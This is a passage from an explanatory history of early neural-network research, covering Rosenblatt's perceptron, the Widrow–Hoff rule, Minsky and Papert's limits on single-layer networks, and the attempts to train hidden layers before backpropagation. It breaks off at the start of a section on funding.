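# The neural-network booms of 1958 and 1986: why they stalled and what changed before deep learning

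## Neural networks and their three periods of growth

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples rather than following rules written by people. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections until its outputs come close to the right ones. Chatbots, translation software and image recognition use neural networks today, but the approach is nearly as old as the digital computer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described such a network as a model of the brain, and the idea attracted money and excitement for some years. Most of both had gone by the late 1960s. A second wave of interest began in 1986 and declined during the 1990s. The third began around 2012 and continues.

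### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, which is the adjustable strength of the connection it arrives on, and adds up the results. In the simplest design, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

*Learning Internal Representations* (1986), a chapter in the two-volume book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contains a simple unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1.5. If both connections have a weight of 1, two active inputs give a sum of 2, which turns the unit on, but one active input gives a sum of only 1, which is too low. The unit therefore detects "both inputs on". With a threshold of 0.5, it would detect "at least one input on".

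A threshold makes training awkward because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output but sometimes flips it. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The usual formula is y = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the weighted sum minus the threshold. With the weights and threshold above, two active inputs give an output of 0.62, and one gives 0.38.

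Suppose the right answers are 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases. An output of 0.62 for both inputs is too low, and raising both weights from 1 to 1.1 lifts it to 0.67. But the same change also lifts the output for a single active input from 0.38 to 0.40, where the right answer is 0. Rumelhart and colleagues dealt with such conflicts by using a single measure of error for the whole set of examples, half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. In the small unit, raising only the two weights increases this error slightly, from 0.230 to 0.233. Raising the threshold to 1.65 at the same time reduces it to 0.214. Training by many small steps like this, each in the direction that lowers the error, is called gradient descent.

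A single unit cannot do much, so networks arrange units in layers, with the inputs at one end, the outputs at the other, and often one or more layers in between. The 1986 chapter puts its "both inputs on" unit in a middle layer. An output unit with a threshold of 0.5 receives the two inputs directly, with weights of 1, and the middle unit's output, with a weight of −2. If one input is on, the output unit gets 1 and turns on. If both are on, it gets 2 from the inputs and −2 from the middle unit, so it stays off. The network therefore detects when exactly one input is on.

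The middle unit belongs to a hidden layer, and hidden layers caused most of the difficulty in this history. The training examples include the right answer for the output unit but not for the middle unit, so they provide no direct way to judge how well the middle unit did. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues made widely known, solves this by computing how the final error depends on every weight in the network. They demonstrated it on a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible input patterns, the network could identify which patterns were symmetrical about their middle.

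Rosenblatt's perceptron also had units between its input and output, but fixed, random connections determined which inputs they responded to. Learning changed only how strongly these units affected the output. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore did not consider them true hidden units.

### The rival approach

For most of this period, "artificial intelligence" meant symbolic AI, not neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes this dominant tradition as treating intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. To make a machine answer questions about family relationships, a programmer in this tradition would write rules such as "an aunt is the sister of a parent, or the wife of an uncle."

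Rumelhart and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to a network that had been given no rules. They drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people, and broke them down into 104 facts such as "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". They trained the network on 100 of these, and it then got the remaining four right. Some of its hidden units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although the input marked neither. Four held-out facts are a small test, but the demonstration shows the difference between the camps well, because training formed something in the network's weights that does the job of the rule a person would supply in the other camp.

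The view that intelligence can be explained or built this way is called connectionism, and Rosenblatt already used the word "connectionist" for his own position in 1958. The research programme around the 1986 volumes took their title, parallel distributed processing (PDP), as its name.

### 1958, 1986, 2012

The perceptron period of growth ran from 1958 to the mid-1960s. In the lecture slides *Neural networks, 1900*, Yuxi Liu (2024) dates most of Rosenblatt's work to 1957–1964. Groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute also built learning machines in those years. By the end of the decade, according to Olazaran, the debate over neural networks had been settled against them and symbolic AI dominated the field.

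The next period of growth ran from 1986 to the early 1990s. It started with backpropagation and the PDP volumes, and it brought in physicists and engineers as well as psychologists.

The third period began around 2012, when researchers entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. A computer-vision researcher interviewed for *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recalls that the best conventional entries had an error rate of about 27 percent, compared with 17 percent for the network. Deep learning now refers to networks with many layers trained in this way.

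### What counts as a boom, a stall or a false start

A boom is a period in which a method rapidly gains researchers, money and public attention. A stall is a period after a boom in which the method loses researchers, money or standing to its rivals. A method in a stall need not disappear, and neural networks never did. A false start is a boom and the stall that ends it, in a method that later succeeds. A false start is recognizable only in hindsight, so nobody in 1970 could have known whether the perceptron was a false start or a dead end.

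Each of these leaves traces that one can count, though the counts do not always agree.

The number of researchers is the most direct measure of a boom. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, two management scholars at MIT whose figures Olazaran reports, used a database of 2,740 abstracts to estimate that the neural-network community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. They also give a growth rate of 60 percent for those years, but a sixfold rise in two years is closer to 145 percent a year. Attendance at neural-network meetings also rose, from about 60 people at one in Santa Barbara in 1985 to 1,500 at one in San Diego in 1987. These figures are evidence of enthusiasm, not that the method worked, and Rappa and Debackere themselves called many of the newcomers "bandwagoners".

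Funding is evidence of what funders believed, but a proposed programme may shrink a great deal before anyone approves it, as happened at DARPA, the US military's research agency, at the end of the 1980s.

Publications look like the most objective measure. Cardon and colleagues compared the academic impact over time of 106,278 papers on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, all from the Web of Science, a database of scholarly work. Symbolic AI leads from the early 1960s, as expected. Surprisingly, neural networks move clearly ahead in the mid-1990s, when they were supposedly stalling.

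The ratio between the two sets of papers doesn't show the second stall, probably because it compares neural networks only with symbolic AI, which was itself in trouble by then. The search terms cover expert systems and logic programming on one side and perceptrons and backpropagation on the other. They omit support vector machines, the statistical classifiers that competed with networks in the 1990s, so the ratio cannot show networks losing ground to them. The search also includes papers that merely apply a network to a problem in another field, which says little about the method's standing among people who study learning. The case for a second stall therefore has to rest on other evidence.

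The best measure of whether a method works is how it performs against rival methods on a common test, such as the ImageNet contest. This requires a test that both sides accept, and for much of this history there was none.

### How far it is the same method

The booms of 1958 and 1986 count as false starts only if the perceptron, the networks of 1986 and present language models belong to one family. All three have units that compute weighted sums and a training process that sets the weights from examples, but they otherwise differ quite a lot.

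| | Perceptron | 1986 network | Present language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operation | Weighted sum, then a threshold | Weighted sum, then a smooth function | Weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, plus attention |
| Where learning happens | Last layer | Every layer | Every layer |
| What drives learning | Activity of the units in the 1958 article, error in a later rule | Error, through backpropagation | Error, through backpropagation |
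| Number of weights | 12,000 in Tobermory, a speech machine of the 1960s | 576 in the family-tree network | Billions or more |
| Examples | Patterns on an artificial retina | 100 facts about two families | Very large collections of text |

Error-driven learning belongs to the perceptron period, but not to the three learning schemes compared in Rosenblatt's 1958 article. Accounts of the perceptron often skip this qualification to the entry on what drives learning. In all three schemes, units gain strength by being active. In one, the gain is permanent. In another, the units share a constant supply of it, and in the last, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones. None of them compares an output with a right answer. Rumelhart and colleagues credit the well-known rule that does, the perceptron-convergence procedure, to Rosenblatt's later book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*.

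According to Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, Tobermory, which Rosenblatt's group built between 1961 and 1967, had 12,000 weights and filled a room. That is about twenty times as many weights as the layout of the family-tree network implies, so scale does not explain why the demonstrations of 1986 were persuasive.

The resemblance between the networks of 1986 and today's is much closer. Jay McClelland, a psychologist who worked on the PDP volumes, says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that backpropagation is the basis of all the deep learning systems developed since. The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalls that in 2012 Fei-Fei Li, whose group had built ImageNet, asked the network pioneer Yann LeCun whether the winning model differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun answered that they were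 exactly the same. This is one person's memory of a remark that flattered LeCun's own work, and "exactly" overstates the similarity, but the remark is about right for the central learning method.

Today's language models differ from the networks of 1986 in their design and training task. Their design, the transformer, includes a step called attention, which computes for each word how much every earlier word should contribute. This lets a model use a sentence from several pages back. The models learn to predict the next word of a text, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. McClelland estimates that they need about 100,000 times as much data as a person does to learn a language.

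The conditions of the 1990s stall were therefore closer to today's than those of the 1960s stall. In the 1960s researchers had a method related to today's but no workable way to train its hidden layers. In the 1990s they had one, but networks still lost ground. This history raises the questions of what changed between the 1990s and 2012, and whether the growth since 2012 could stall too, now that researchers have had a way to train hidden layers for forty years.

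## How the perceptron learned, and what was promised for it

Rosenblatt's perceptron became famous before anyone had built one. On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for his work at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, presented the project to the press in Washington. The reporters saw a program running on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, an ordinary digital computer. The Mark I, the room-sized machine in most photographs, came later.

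### The demonstration of July 1958

The program simulated a perceptron, working out the signal from each unit in turn. It received squares on either the left or the right side of a field and had to learn to respond differently to the two. An online history, *Mark I Perceptron*, says it learned to do this in about 50 trials. But the *New York Times* of 13 July, which Olazaran quotes, reported that Rosenblatt said 30 to 40 squares were enough, and that the program answered correctly 97 times in 100 trials. The demonstration was interesting because nobody had written a rule for telling left from right.

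The problem was very easy, though. Two squares on the left often cover some of the same points, while a square on the left and one on the right never do. Giving every point on the left a weight of 1 and every point on the right a weight of −1 is enough to solve it. Olazaran notes that the perceptron sorted pictures by how much they overlapped, not by their geometry. He thought it would have failed to tell triangles from squares of about the same size if both could appear on either side.

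Rosenblatt expected more than this. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer, he calculated how well a perceptron would tell apart two shapes about as similar as a square and a circle. With 100 association units for each response and 100 training examples of each shape, it would be right 92 percent of the time on figures it had already seen and 85 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He wrote that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but the curves he printed came from his calculations.

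### The Mark I

The Mark I Perceptron had been built by February 1960, and *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explained how to run it. A camera facing the picture held 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid in place of film. Each photocell was either on or off. Wires ran from the photocells, effectively at random, to 512 association units. Each connection counted as +1 or −1, and an association unit switched on when its total passed a threshold. Eight response units then added up the signals from the association units and switched on or off to give the answer.

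All the learning took place between the association units and the response units. Each association unit sent its signal through a potentiometer, an adjustable resistor like a volume knob, which a small electric motor could turn. The signal could be anything from −11 to +11 volts. Each association unit normally fed only one response unit, so the machine had 512 trainable weights, and the positions of the 512 knobs were its memory. Even at the full correcting voltage, a motor turned its knob only about a sixteenth of a turn per minute, and wiping the memory before a new experiment took about 20 minutes.

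To train the machine, an operator showed it a picture, looked at the response lamps and flipped a switch for each wrong response. This sent a correcting voltage only to the motors of the active association units. The operator checked every few seconds and reset the switch once the response was correct. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (2026) describes film from the mid-1960s of a similar session with slides of faces. The machine classified George Harrison, the long-haired Beatle, as a woman, and the researcher pressed "wrong".

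The Mark I could also run the activity-driven schemes of 1958, but Hay and colleagues advised that correcting errors generally worked better.

### The learning rule

Rosenblatt published the error-correcting rule in 1960, a year and a half after the press conference. For a single response unit, it changes the weight of connection i by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

where t is the right answer, o is the unit's actual output, vᵢ is the signal arriving on the connection, and η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. If the output is right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. If the output is 0 and should be 1, every active connection gains η. If it is 1 and should be 0, every active connection loses η. The threshold moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, since raising it makes the unit harder to switch on.

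The problem OR, in which the right answer is 1 if at least one of two inputs is on, is small enough to work through by hand. Let η be 1, let both weights and the threshold start at 0, and let the unit switch on when its sum is above the threshold. The four examples come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, again and again. Only mistakes change anything, and there are four of them:

| Pass | Inputs | Right answer | Output | First weight | Second weight | Threshold |
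|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three columns show the values after each correction. In the fourth pass the unit gets all four examples right, and its values no longer change. The corrections did not steadily improve the results, since the first one fixed example 01 but broke 00, which had been right.

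### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights and threshold classifies every example correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the examples, provided that each example keeps reappearing. The result was not obvious, because one correction can undo another. Marvin Minsky, later the best-known critic of perceptrons, told an interviewer that he had not believed it at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

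In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff published a tidier proof that also puts a limit on the number of mistakes. Each example is a list of numbers x, with an extra entry that is always 1, and the weights are a list w, whose extra entry is minus the threshold. The weighted sum minus the threshold is then w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The label y is +1 if the right answer is 1, and −1 if it is 0. With η = 1 and all weights starting at zero, each mistake adds yx to w.

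The perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes as it learns, where R is the length of the longest example and γ, the margin, measures how cleanly the classes separate. A margin of γ means that some vector u of length 1 makes y(u·x) at least γ for every example x with label y.

The proof compares how fast u·w and the length of w grow. Every mistake raises u·w by at least γ, so after k mistakes u·w is at least kγ. Each mistake also changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative because the unit misclassified x, so the squared length grows by at most R² per mistake, and after k mistakes the length of w is at most R√k. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot be greater than the length of w. Therefore kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

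In the OR problem, R² is 3, from the example with both inputs on. The best possible margin is 1/3, which comes from weights of 2 and 2 and a threshold of 1, scaled down to length 1. The limit is therefore 27 mistakes, and the run above made four.

The theorem's condition, that a solution exists, matters more than its limit on the number of corrections. If no setting of the weights gets every example right, the corrections go on forever, and the theorem doesn't show how to find out beforehand whether such a setting exists. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can answer that question efficiently for a given list of examples, so Olazaran is too pessimistic in calling it computationally intractable. But in the Mark I the answer also depended on whether the random wiring produced association units that made the classes separable.

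Even where a solution exists, training may take a long time, because halving the margin quadruples the theorem's limit on the number of corrections. The theorem also covers only the training examples, so a perceptron that has learned all of them may still do badly on a new picture.

### A rival rule from Stanford

In June 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's publication, the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a rule of their own. Widrow told Olazaran that the two groups had worked independently. The new rule looks almost the same:

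Δwᵢ = η(t − s)vᵢ

The Widrow–Hoff rule, also known as the least-mean-squares rule, calculates the error from s, the weighted sum minus the threshold, before the unit turns it into a 0 or a 1. Its correction therefore grows with the size of the error, while the perceptron rule makes a correction of the same size whether the unit was slightly or badly wrong.

This makes the rule gradient descent on a single layer. Half the squared error on one example is ½(t − s)², and its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(t − s)vᵢ, so the rule moves each weight downhill in proportion to the slope. The same calculation doesn't work for the perceptron's output, which has no useful slope.

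On the OR problem, the smallest total squared error comes from two weights of 0.5 and a threshold of −0.25. The sums are then 0.25 for no active inputs, 0.75 for one and 1.25 for two. If everything above 0.5 counts as a 1, all four answers are right, although each sum misses its target by 0.25. In its usual form the rule goes on correcting such misses even when the classification is right. (Olazaran describes a version that skips them, but that would no longer minimise the total error.)

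When no perfect solution exists, the Widrow–Hoff rule, with small steps, settles near a reasonable compromise, whereas the perceptron rule never settles. But it may misclassify a few examples that the perceptron rule would eventually get right. The Widrow–Hoff rule mattered more in the long run because backpropagation grew out of it.

Widrow and Hoff also had neater hardware. They called their unit the adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron", and stored its weights in resistors about a centimetre long that changed value by electroplating. The device was the size of a small suitcase. Widrow recalled taking it to Cornell and solving a small problem in front of Rosenblatt's group, who "had a hell of a time" getting the Mark I to do the same. He blamed the Mark I's random wiring, which he thought broke up any structure in the picture before learning began. Rosenblatt replied that nature wired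 the retina that way.

A competitor told this story about thirty years later, but another group came to the same view of the wiring. Around 1959 Rosenblatt visited the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) uninvited, looking for engineers who could build a better adjustable weight. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem, and from 1960 the US Army funded their MINOS series of machines. They had read recent work on vision in cats and frogs, which suggested that the early stages pick out lines and other features, so they replaced the random connections with designed ones. In the first version, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the picture, and each copy passed through a mask that tested for one feature. The results went to 66 units with 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores.

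MINOS did not perform very impressively. In an early test, it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke. These errors were on slides it had trained on, so it would probably have done worse on new ones. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete to say much more. Widrow and the SRI group both later left the field.

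### What people said in 1958

The most famous sentence about the perceptron appeared in the *New York Times* on 8 July 1958. It announced the "embryo" of a computer expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper attributed this expectation to the Navy, not to Rosenblatt, and added, without naming a source, that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. According to the marketing blog Visionary Marketing (2024), the Navy also planned to build its first "thinking machine" in about a year for $100,000.

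Five days later the paper attributed the predictions about people and translation to Rosenblatt himself, along with predictions that perceptrons would recognize print, handwriting and spoken commands, though it also reported that translation would require another, difficult step. Other publications were less restrained. The *New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain, and a paper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran a headline about a "Frankenstein Monster". In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

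The complaint is only partly fair, because the reporters exaggerated but Rosenblatt's own claims gave them plenty of material. His 1958 magazine article did not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness, but it opened by announcing the birth of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He described speech translation as one stage beyond what then seemed attainable. He also predicted machines that would write abstracts for libraries, help to land aircraft and explore space. A year later he wrote that a machine could now have original ideas.

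The Navy had reason to welcome the attention. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR and took part in the press conference, told Olazaran that a government agency needs publicity to keep its public support. Researchers in symbolic AI resented the coverage, though the press later covered their own field in the same way. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, a prediction he denied making.

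Rosenblatt's scientific claims were narrower. He admitted in the 1958 article that a simple perceptron left to learn alone ends up giving the same response to everything. He thought letting the weights decay over time would fix this, and he offered a theorem that such a machine would sort any environment into meaningful classes without a teacher. This was his boldest technical claim, but the learning rules that influenced other researchers in the 1960s did need a teacher.

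The article also warns against expecting practical uses soon, and says the next stage might take "two years or ten years". In 1960 someone asked Rosenblatt whether the aim was to copy human learning or to improve on it. He answered that they wanted to find out how far copying it was feasible, and that whether a better way of learning existed was an empirical question he could not yet answer. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reprint his answer in *perceptron*, among poems made from documents of the period. By 1962 he was calling motor-driven weights an intolerable solution for very large systems, and he conceded that his approach still lacked some of the mathematics it needed. Rosenblatt (1962) claimed to have established "a number of fundamental principles" that inventors were free to use, a much more modest claim than that of a machine that knows it exists.

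### How the predictions turned out

Most of the predictions eventually came true. The approximate dates below show when machines could do each task well enough to be useful, by any method.

| Prediction | Source in 1958 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A working perceptron in about a year | Navy and Rosenblatt | By early 1960 |
| Land aircraft automatically | Rosenblatt | 1960s, without neural networks |
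| Read printed pages | Rosenblatt | 1970s, for ordinary typefaces |
| Read handwriting | Rosenblatt | Around 1990 for digits, 2010s for general text |
| Obey spoken commands | Rosenblatt | 1990s in limited form, 2010s in everyday use |
| Recognise people and name them | Rosenblatt | Around 2014, in ordinary photographs |
| Translate speech almost at once | Rosenblatt | Around 2012 to 2015 |
| Write abstracts of documents | Rosenblatt | Around 2020, with fluent prose |
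| Walk | Navy | 1970s in laboratories, 2000s with good balance |
| Reproduce itself | Navy | Not yet, for a physical machine |
| Be conscious of its existence | Navy | Unknown, as there is no agreed test |

The only prediction with a firm date was for the machine itself, and it was off by only months. Rosenblatt was right that neural networks would recognise people and translate speech, but that took more than fifty years, and the networks that succeeded trained many layers. In 1958 he had no evidence relevant to either task, since his program could tell left from right and his calculations concerned simple shapes.

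## What the perceptron could not do, and how the first boom ended

The perceptron rule finds weights that solve a problem whenever such weights exist, but for some very small problems none do. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose a single threshold unit could compute exclusive-or with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. It switches on when its weighted sum is above θ, so each example sets a requirement:

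| Inputs | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be above θ. This contradicts the last requirement, so no weights work, and the perceptron rule would keep making corrections forever.

On a graph with one input on each axis, the four examples are the corners of a square, and the two whose correct output is 1 are diagonally opposite. No straight line can separate them from the other two. Two classes are linearly separable if a line can divide them, or a plane or hyperplane when there are more than two inputs. A single unit can learn to separate only such classes.

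The small network from the 1986 volumes removes the contradiction with its one hidden unit. Because that unit is on only when both inputs are, its weight of −2 changes the last requirement to w₁ + w₂ − 2 ≤ θ and leaves the other three unchanged. Setting w₁ and w₂ to 1 and θ to 0.5 then satisfies all four.

A single unit can solve 14 of the 16 possible two-input problems, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three inputs it can solve 104 of 256, and with four inputs only 1,882 of 65,536, which is less than 3 percent. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because most of those problems are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want a machine to learn.

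The Mark I also had association units before its trainable weights, so it was more than a single unit. If the random wiring produced an association unit that responded only to two particular points together, the machine could learn exclusive-or for those points. The common claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is therefore true of one unit but not of Rosenblatt's whole design. The harder question is how much of the picture the association units need as input.

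### Order, parity and connectedness

In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT in 1963, found a way to measure this. They let each association unit compute anything about the points it was connected to, but limited the number of those points. The order of a problem is the smallest limit at which some weighted vote of such units always gives the right answer.

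Exclusive-or has order 2, because one unit has to receive both inputs. Some problems that look much harder also have a low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, and a perceptron can check this with units that are each connected to three points. Each unit switches on if two points belong to the figure but the point halfway between them does not, and the figure is convex if no unit switches on. A perceptron can also check whether exactly 50 points, or any other fixed number, are lit, using only units connected to two points.

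Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, is as bad as a problem can be. At least one unit has to see every point in the picture. The proof has three steps:

1. Minsky and Papert showed that one can replace the association units with simpler ones, called masks, without raising the order. A mask switches on when all the points in some fixed set are lit.
2. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, not on which ones. One can therefore average the weights over every rearrangement of the points, after which all masks of the same size have the same weight.
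3. If m points are lit, the number of active masks of size j is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial in m of degree j. If no mask covers more than k points, the whole weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most k. But as m goes from 0 to n, the number of points in the picture, the sum has to cross the threshold n times, because the right answer changes at every step. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

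Exclusive-or is parity for two points, and the four inequalities are the smallest case of this result.

Computing parity also requires very large weights. One way to compute it with masks is to give single points a weight of 1, pairs −2, triples 4, and so on, doubling the weight and changing its sign each time. If the weights are whole numbers, the mask that covers all n points must have a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, ignoring its sign. That is 524,288 for 20 points and about 10¹²⁰ for the Mark I's 400 photocells. The Mark I stored its weights as the positions of volume knobs, which could not be set precisely enough to represent weights over such a range.

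Connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, matters more for vision. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) gave a short proof that a perceptron cannot detect it if each unit receives input from only a small area. The figures for the proof can be drawn with three long horizontal bars. At the left end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or bottom bar, and another stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is connected if the strokes join different pairs of bars, but if they join the same pair, the third bar is loose.

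When both strokes are at the top, the figure is disconnected and the perceptron's sum is not above the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so the units near the left end must raise the sum above the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down also connects it, so the units near the right end must do the same. Moving both strokes down disconnects the figure again, but both groups of units still raise the sum, because no unit receives input from both ends. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure as connected, the same contradiction that arises with exclusive-or.

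The stronger theorem drops the limit on area and limits only the number of points each unit can take input from. Connectedness has no finite order, meaning that the number of points some unit must take input from grows without limit as the picture gets larger. Minsky and Papert calculated that this number is many hundreds for a 100-by-100 grid. According to Olazaran, an association unit in the Mark I could receive at most 40 connections.

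An ordinary computer program can easily solve both parity and connectedness. For parity, it looks at the points one by one and switches its answer at each lit point. For connectedness, it starts at any lit point, marks every lit point it can reach, and checks whether any are left unmarked. Minsky and Papert were surprised by how little memory connectedness needed. They used the comparison to argue that some tasks suit step-by-step computation much better than a single parallel vote.

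Parity is still difficult for neural networks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers with "hard" attention, where each attention step picks out only the most relevant position, cannot compute it. Real language models use a softer kind of attention, for which the proof needs extra assumptions, and a model that cannot compute parity for strings of any length may still handle short ones. Writing out intermediate steps avoids much of the difficulty, because the model only has to combine its running answer with one new digit at a time. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on parity and 11 other tasks with and without such steps. A smaller, older model that the researchers had trained on this kind of problem did best on the three tasks that most clearly require step-by-step composition, including parity, and its written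 steps were much shorter.

A language model that writes down a total without counting can still get the answer wrong. In an example from *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its internal reasoning switched off, had to say whether a list of 25 ones and zeros contained more ones than zeros. It wrote that there were 13 ones and answered incorrectly. A single threshold unit with equal weights does this task perfectly.

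### The conjecture about more layers

All these theorems concern one layer of trainable weights on top of association units that are each connected to only part of the picture. They don't apply to networks with more layers. A network can compute the parity of eight points by taking exclusive-or in pairs, combining the four results in pairs, and then combining the remaining two, so no unit needs more than a few inputs. The enormous weights are also unnecessary if hidden units can be connected to every point. Three hidden units that detect whether at least one, at least two and all three points are lit, with output weights of 1, −1 and 1, compute the parity of three points. The same design works for any number of points.

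Minsky and Papert knew that such networks exist, but they doubted whether anyone could train them. Near the end of the book they wrote that they saw no reason why the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, should carry over to many layers. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They gave no proof and allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem.

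The judgement was wrong, since all of today's deep learning is an extension of this kind, but it was a reasonable guess in 1969. Widrow had trained two layers together only in a very small machine, and neither he nor Rosenblatt nor the SRI group had found a general rule for larger ones. Even after backpropagation, success came slowly. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, pointed out that a network in the 1986 volumes needed 2,232 presentations, or 558 passes through four examples, to learn exclusive-or. He thought a believer could take this as proof that neural networks were alive, and a sceptic could add that they were barely so.

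Many readers took the theorems and the guess as one result. Papert wrote that the field of AI had treated the book as proof that neural networks were useless in general, although more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do. He blamed AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, so that any limit on a mechanism counts as a refutation. This explanation is partly an excuse. Papert conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the approach, and its introduction dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

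### Attempts to train hidden layers

Researchers had known about the limits for years. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins published a review of learning machines, which Olazaran quotes at length, in an engineering journal, the *Proceedings of the IRE*. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show what a single layer cannot do, and noted that the share of solvable problems falls quickly as inputs are added. He explained that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had found a general way to decide what the middle layers should learn. In the same volume, Minsky wrote that perceptrons with random connections could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts.

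Rosenblatt did not dispute much of this. His 1962 book lists 15 open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently. Separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness, was one of two problems he called the "most baffling impediments" to progress. He had also worked on perceptrons with two layers of association units. First-layer units that responded to the same feature in different places could all feed one second-layer unit, so the machine would recognise the feature wherever it appeared. He thought this was a considerable improvement, but admitted his equations for these machines were hard to turn into numbers.

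Widrow's group at Stanford came closer to a working method. They combined several adalines into a machine called the madaline, in which a fixed unit took a majority vote. Suppose three of five adalines vote −1 and two vote +1, but the right answer is +1. Only one vote has to change, so the training procedure uses the Widrow–Hoff rule to correct whichever of the three has the sum closest to zero. In 1962 William Ridgway, one of Widrow's students, found that this procedure usually reached a solution if the machine was capable of one. The group's largest madaline had 1,000 weights.

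This rule trains a layer whose units have no target outputs of their own, but it depends on the next layer being fixed. Because that layer always takes a majority vote, it is easy to work out which first-layer changes would correct the result. Widrow also tried machines in which both layers could learn. The procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible and adjusted the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes worked. In 1962 he reported good results with three adalines feeding a fourth. But the group never found a general rule for larger machines, and Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

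The MINOS machines at SRI had the same structure as the madaline, with groups of 11 units voting on each output, and their builders met the same obstacle. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in a 1965 book that giving the votes different strengths would make the machine more powerful. But nobody knew an efficient way to adjust those strengths and the first-layer weights together. Charles Rosen, who led the project, called this the most critical problem and said everybody was aware of it.

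Both groups then left the field. SRI's second Army contract ran until January 1966. By then the group had hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group moved on to Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic methods to plan its actions. Peter Hart, who arrived in 1966, recalled that the group already thought in terms of programs and representations, not networks.

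Widrow moved to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to clean up a signal. The Widrow–Hoff rule worked very well there, with a single layer and no threshold. It let antennas suppress jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow linked the change of direction to Hoff's departure for Intel in "about 1965 or 1966", but Intel was founded in 1968, so his date is unreliable. His group's 1967 paper on adaptive antennas does fit a change in the mid-1960s.

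### The money

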